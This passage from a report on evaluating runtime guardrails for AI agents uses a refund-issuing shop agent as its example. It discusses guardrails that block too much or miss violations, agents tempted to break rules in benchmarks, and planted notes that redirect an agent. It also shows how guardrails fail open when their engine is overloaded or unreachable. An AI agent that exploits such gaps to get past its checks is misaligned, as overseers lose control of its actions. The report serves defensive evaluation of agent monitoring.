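| Expected verdict | Guardrail allows | Guardrail asks | Guardrail denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | right | needless delay | wrongful block |
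| Ask for approval | missed violation | right | wrongful block |
| Deny | missed violation | depends on the employee | right |

The shop should report the bottom middle cell separately and test it with real employees by mixing forbidden refunds into their normal queue on a test account.

The base rate matters here as well. About 43% of the actions in this test were forbidden, and 95% of the interventions fell on forbidden actions. If only 0.5% of actions were forbidden, as in the shop's example, about 10% of interventions would fall on forbidden actions at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

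### What the benchmarks leave open

The rules in these tests are known in advance. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline policy and tested them on tasks built around that policy. They suggest freezing the checks and trying them on new tasks, which would show whether the checks also work for requests the team didn't anticipate.

Fifty tasks is also a small sample, and repeating the same tasks more times doesn't fix that. In the first experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4.0 to 21.2 points, and with three times as many trials of the same 50 tasks it was 4.1 to 21.3. The gain also depends heavily on which tasks are used. It was 30 points on eight tasks picked for this kind of failure and 12.4 on all 50. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks that tempt agents to break rules, but found none that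 met all their conditions.

Approvals in τ²-bench come from simulated customers, so these tests can't show how long a real refund would wait for approval or how carefully a person would read the request. The FORGE researchers had to tell their simulated customer not to end the conversation while an action it had approved was still pending.

### Should safety be the only measure?

A guardrail should be judged on the legitimate actions it blocks as well as the violations it misses. If only missed violations count, the best guardrail is one that refuses every refund. *What Can Be Enforced?* likewise mentions that a guardrail may obtain a statistical safety certificate by blocking everything. Missed violations may still deserve more weight, because a refund paid to a fraudster is usually gone, while a customer whom the guardrail wrongly refuses can still turn to an employee.

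People often argue that wrongful blocks are a safety problem because teams switch off a guardrail that blocks too much. Suppose a strict guardrail misses 5% of violations and a milder one misses 10%, and all teams face similar numbers of violations. If 6% of teams switch off the strict guardrail and none switch off the milder one, about 10.7% of violations get through with the strict guardrail (0.94 × 5% + 6%), compared with 10% with the milder one.

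The evidence for this reply is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It says users avoid the prompts either with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools but takes work to maintain, or with a setting that turns off all prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. This is a company's account of its own users, and it concerns requests for approval, not refusals, so it doesn't establish how many wrongful blocks a team will tolerate.

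Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which automated checks replace most of the prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, the checks wrongly block 0.4% of real traffic and miss 17% of real actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic accepts missing about one in six of those actions in exchange for few interruptions, and warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. That miss rate might be tolerable for edits that a programmer can undo, but it would be hard to defend for refunds.

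None of the benchmark studies could test the reply, because their agents had no way to switch the guardrail off. The shop can gather evidence from its own staff by counting the refunds they pay by hand after a block and the requests to exempt a tool from checks. It can then see whether both rise in the weeks after a rule with many wrongful blocks takes effect.

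## Published requirements and how to combine the tests

The shop now has several dozen test results for each guardrail it is considering. Before deciding how much each result should count, it can look at what others already require of a guardrail.

### The AARM specification

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes nine requirements for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. A system must meet the first six to qualify as AARM-compliant. The other three are recommendations.

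| Requirement | What the system does | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Interception | Stops each action before it takes effect, and has no fail-open mode | Send an action that a rule denies; check that nothing happens and a record exists |
| R2 Context | Remembers earlier actions, the data read and the user's request | Run several actions; check that the engine receives the earlier ones |
| R3 Policy and intent | Checks the rules and whether the action fits the request | Set up a policy for each class of action |
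| R4 Verdicts | Can allow, deny, modify, ask for approval and defer | Produce each verdict once |
| R5 Receipts | Signs a record of every action | Check the fields and the signature |
| R6 Identity | Links each action to a user, service account, agent and session | Act as different users; check the records |
| R7 Drift (recommended) | Measures how far actions stray from the request | Run a sequence that strays gradually |
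| R8 Telemetry (recommended) | Sends events to security software | Check that they arrive |
| R9 Least privilege (recommended) | Issues narrow credentials for each action | Try to write with a credential for reading |

The paper came out in February 2026 and describes Errico as an independent researcher. In April, Errico wrote in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026) that he had developed AARM through product research at Vanta, which sells compliance software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, confirmed the transfer in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), with Errico staying on as chair of the working group.

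R3 goes further than a rule engine that only checks whether the policy permits an action. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for a sales summary for the company's leadership. The agent reads customer data and then tries to email an outside address. It has permission for both steps, but together they don't fit the request, so the system denies the email. R7 suggests a way to measure the fit:

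d(r₀, a_n) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(a_n))

Here r₀ is the original request, a_n is the current action, and "embed" turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Errico leaves each user to calibrate the threshold for *d*.

This check is weaker for a refund agent because the customer states the intent. If a fraudster asks for a refund, issuing it matches the request. Intent checks can help when a planted note redirects the agent, but the shop still needs its ownership and fraud rules.

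### Deferral and receipts

Errico requires a system to defer an action in three cases: a rule reads a context field that is still empty, two rules with the same priority disagree, or a confidence score falls below a set threshold. Under the first case, the system would defer the refund that Cedar allows when the fraud flag is missing. Under the second, it also defers a 150-euro refund on a flagged order if the small-refund rule, which allows the refund, and the fraud rule, which denies it, have the same priority. The shop has to give the fraud rule a higher priority for the system to deny the refund instead of deferring it.

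A deferred action also holds up every action that depends on its result. While the refund is deferred, the agent could still look up another order, but it couldn't send an email that quotes the refund's transaction number. If too many actions are waiting in one session, the system has to deny new ones. Each deferral needs a deadline, after which the system denies the action by default.

Errico recommends, but does not require, denying an approval request when its deadline passes. He does require the action to stay blocked until a decision arrives. A vendor could read the recommendation as permission to release a 600-euro refund after two days of silence, so the shop should test what happens when nobody answers and not rely on the label.

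The receipts under R5 contain the action, the context at the time, the identities, the verdict, the matching policy, the reason and the outcome, and anyone with the public key can check the signature offline. The required fields include the policy but not its version, so the shop might not know which limit applied in a given week. Errico recommends a hash chain for the session's context but doesn't require one for the receipts, so a receipt could be deleted without leaving a trace. The verification step for receipts also leaves out modified actions. If the guardrail reduces a refund from 180 to 150 euros, the shop should check that the receipt shows both amounts.

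### The conflict over failing open

R1 forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. Errico's descriptions of where to install the system are less strict:

| Place | Behaviour when the policy service is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Fails closed |
| Inside the agent's program | Configurable, with fail-closed recommended |
| Inside the infrastructure of a company that hosts the agent | Configurable, as long as fail-closed is one of the options |

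A hosting company could therefore ship its product in fail-open mode and meet the requirements for hosted agents while violating R1. The most sensible reading is that R1 takes precedence, because compliance depends on R1 to R6. But Errico's comparison table lists installation inside the agent's program as sufficient for compliance, without mentioning the fail-open setting.

The verification step doesn't resolve the conflict either. It sends a forbidden action to a working engine, so a guardrail that pays every refund during an outage would still pass the step. The shorter web version of *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) drops the explicit ban and keeps the more general sentence that no action may bypass the control. A buyer who wants a fail-closed guardrail should therefore write that into the contract and test it by stopping the engine.

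### Gaps in the specification

None of the nine requirements covers simulation. A product can meet all nine without offering replay or a log-only mode, and the shop would then first see the effect of a new rule on real customers.

Requirements for releasing policies are also missing. Errico counts the policy store and the policy-writing process among the parts users must trust, but doesn't require signed versions, staged releases or a way to restore an earlier version.

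No requirement limits how long an ordinary check may take. Errico's comparison table rates the added delay only in words, from "very low" to "medium". When discussing open research questions, he expects fixed rules to take less than a millisecond and the embeddings for R7 to add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, R7 alone would add three seconds to a complaint with 30 tool calls, three times the shop's budget. He also suggests signing receipts after the verdict if the load is high, which means a refund could go out before its receipt exists.

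The six core requirements set no limit on wrongful blocks, so a product that refused half of all valid refunds could still comply.

### NIST and OWASP

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is not specific to AI, but four of its controls match properties of a guardrail.

| Control | Content in brief | Nearest AARM requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SC-24, fail in known state | A failing component enters a state that the organisation chose beforehand | R1, which prescribes the state |
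| AC-25, reference monitor | The access check is tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse | R1, for "always invoked" only |
| CM-14, signed components | Nobody can install selected software without a verified signature | None |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | R5, which has more fields |

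SC-24 lets the organisation choose the state a system fails into, so the shop could let delivery emails fail open and still meet it, but R1 would forbid that. CM-14 applies to software and firmware that the organisation selects, so the shop would have to add its policy files to that selection. Otherwise, a forged refund limit could arrive as a settings change, which CM-14 would not cover.

NIST is also preparing guidance on how to apply the catalogue to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026, the versions for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals. NIST's January draft, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers predictive AI and assumes that an organisation already has the controls NIST prescribes for moderate-impact systems. Of the four controls in the table, only AU-3 belongs to that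 set, so an organisation that starts from that set has to add the other three itself.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has published a list of ten risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", that an agent should have only the autonomy its task needs. The shop could apply this by asking the payment provider to reject any refund above 1,000 euros from the agent's account. That limit would hold even if the guardrail failed open.

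*Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of OWASP's verification standard for AI, is closer to a list of tests. It requires a tool that exceeds its time limit or quota to fail closed, meaning the system terminates it. This only partly solves the problem for refunds, because the payment may already be under way when the tool stops.

### A vendor's own acceptance tests

Arcjet, the vendor whose guardrail can limit refund amounts, tells customers how to test it. Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* lists seven scenarios for each protected tool:

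| Scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Permitted user and input | The tool runs once |
| An enforced rule denies the call | The tool doesn't run |
| The same rule in log-only mode | The result is on record, and the rule doesn't block |
| An input is missing or has the wrong type | The check counts as incomplete, and sensitive tools don't run |
| The guardrail is unreachable or fails | The behaviour that the customer selected |
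| A value should stay on the customer's machine | The raw text doesn't leave it |
| Logging after a permitted action | The event appears with the right action |

Customers should check what the tool did as well as the verdict. The fifth row needs care because a guardrail that allows unchecked refunds passes the test if the customer selected that behaviour, perhaps without noticing. Arcjet's direct client waits two seconds by default and returns "allow" with an error attached if it can't complete a check. An application that looks only for "deny" would then pay the refund. Arcjet's ready-made wrappers for agent frameworks block the tool in the same situation unless somebody changes the setting.

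If a developer forgets to register a client before calling the library's shared check function, the function also returns "allow" with an error.

The seven scenarios don't cover approvals, altered records, older policy versions, speed or error rates. Arcjet's results contain more information about policy versions than AARM requires. They include the revision and can also include a fingerprint of the compiled rules, which helps the shop recompute a verdict later.

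### Why a weighted average can hide a fatal failure

One way to combine the results is to score each property from 0 to 10, multiply each score by a weight, and add the products. In the invented comparison below, guardrail A fails open and guardrail B fails closed.

| Property | Weight | Guardrail A | Score | Guardrail B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine stopped | 15% | Pays every refund | 0 | Pays none | 10 |
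| Fraud flag missing | 15% | Denies | 10 | Defers, then denies | 10 |
| Decision records | 15% | Complete and easy to search | 9 | Complete, hard to search | 7 |
| Trying new rules | 15% | Replay and log-only mode | 10 | Replay only | 5 |
| Policy release | 10% | Back to the old version in 5 minutes | 9 | In 20 minutes | 7 |
| Speed | 15% | p99 of 12 ms | 10 | p99 of 90 ms | 6 |
| Wrongful blocks | 15% | 2 in 1,000 permitted refunds | 9 | 6 in 1,000 | 7 |
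| Total | 100% | | 8.10 | | 7.45 |

A has the highest total score, although anyone who can overload its engine can collect refunds on flagged orders. Its speed and search function offset this weakness in the total, but they wouldn't recover money lost to those refunds.

Raising the weight of the first property fixes this comparison but not the method. A product that scores 0 on a property with weight *w* and 10 on everything else has a total of 10(1 − *w*). If the shop would buy anything that scores 7 or more, *w* has to exceed 30% to rule that product out. The weights add up to 100%, so at most three properties can have a weight that large, and the shop has more than three where a failure could ruin it.

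Multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents, solves the problem only if a failed property gets exactly 0, which makes the total 0. If a slightly generous scorer gives it a 1 instead, and the property has a weight of 15%, a product that scores 10 on the rest still gets 10 × 0.1^0.15, or about 7.1.

### Conditions first, then a comparison

The shop should instead treat some properties as conditions. A product that fails one is out, however good the rest is. A property belongs on this list if no strength elsewhere could make up for its failure. For the refund agent, the list could be:

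1. With the engine stopped, no refund goes out.
2. With the fraud flag missing, no refund goes out.
3. Every payment has a decision record, and the shop can recompute the verdict from it.
4. The engine rejects altered and older policy versions.
5. None of 300 different forbidden test refunds goes out.
6. At least 95 of 100 ordinary permitted refunds go out.

Without the sixth condition, a guardrail that refuses everything would pass. The fifth suits a rule engine, where a single miss points to a fixable mistake. A model judge will probably miss a few, so the shop would need to set a maximum miss rate for it or use it only alongside rules.

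Conditions also have a drawback, because they can rule out a product over a small difference. If the shop required a p99 of at most 50 milliseconds, it would reject a product with a p99 of 51, although no customer could notice the difference. It is therefore better to compare products on speed than to make speed a condition, as long as every check has a deadline. A long list of conditions can also eliminate every product. The shop can then take the refund tool away from the agent and let it only look up orders until a better guardrail is available.

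Guardrail A fails the first condition and B passes all six, so the shop should buy B unless A has a fail-closed setting. With that setting, A's total could rise to 9.6, which would make it the better choice.

The shop would first have to repeat the other tests, because the setting affects them too. If one check in 1,000 times out, the refunds that used to go through in those cases are now blocked, which raises A's wrongful blocks from about 2 to about 3 in 1,000. All the results for a product have to come from the same configuration. Otherwise a vendor can show its speed with recording off and its records with recording on, even though no single configuration gives both results.

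When several products meet all the conditions, the weighted total is a reasonable way to choose between them. The shop should also try a few other weights. If the ranking changes easily, the products are about equally good and the shop can choose on price.

### How much to trust each result

A table of scores treats a sentence from a brochure like a measurement. The shop should note beside each result where it came from:

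| Evidence, weakest first | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | A press release says that a gateway intercepts every action | Nobody may have tested it |
| Vendor test | Khan's tests of SoundGate, which he wrote himself | The developer chose the cases |
| Reproducible test | Arcjet's seven scenarios, which any customer can run | The vendor still chose the scenarios |
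| Independent test | Khan's tests of six agent frameworks that others built | The version or the configuration may differ from the shop's |

A certificate can be hard to place on this scale. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for agents, announced in August that it had achieved AARM conformance and called its enforcement "independently verified". The AARM project's term is "community-verified", which means that the vendor submits evidence and the working group reviews it, with no separate certification body. As Errico explains, an AI interviewer questions the vendor for about an hour and accepts a "yes" only with a screenshot or a document. Conformance is stronger evidence than a press release because outsiders have looked for gaps, but the vendor supplies the evidence, so it is best treated as a reviewed vendor test.

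AARM's lower label, "aligned", means much less than its higher one. According to AARM's *Builder Registry*, a company can be listed as "aligned" without any conformance test. In April, Errico counted 42 companies in the registry, and only three had achieved conformance.

For the six conditions, the shop should accept only tests it has run itself on its own configuration, because one wrong answer on any of them can cost more than all the testing. For the comparison, a vendor's figures are good enough to narrow the candidates.

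A weak source can be sufficient when it admits a fault. Arcjet has no reason to claim falsely that its direct client fails open, so the shop can believe this without a test. If Arcjet claimed that the client fails closed, the shop would need to test it before believing the claim.
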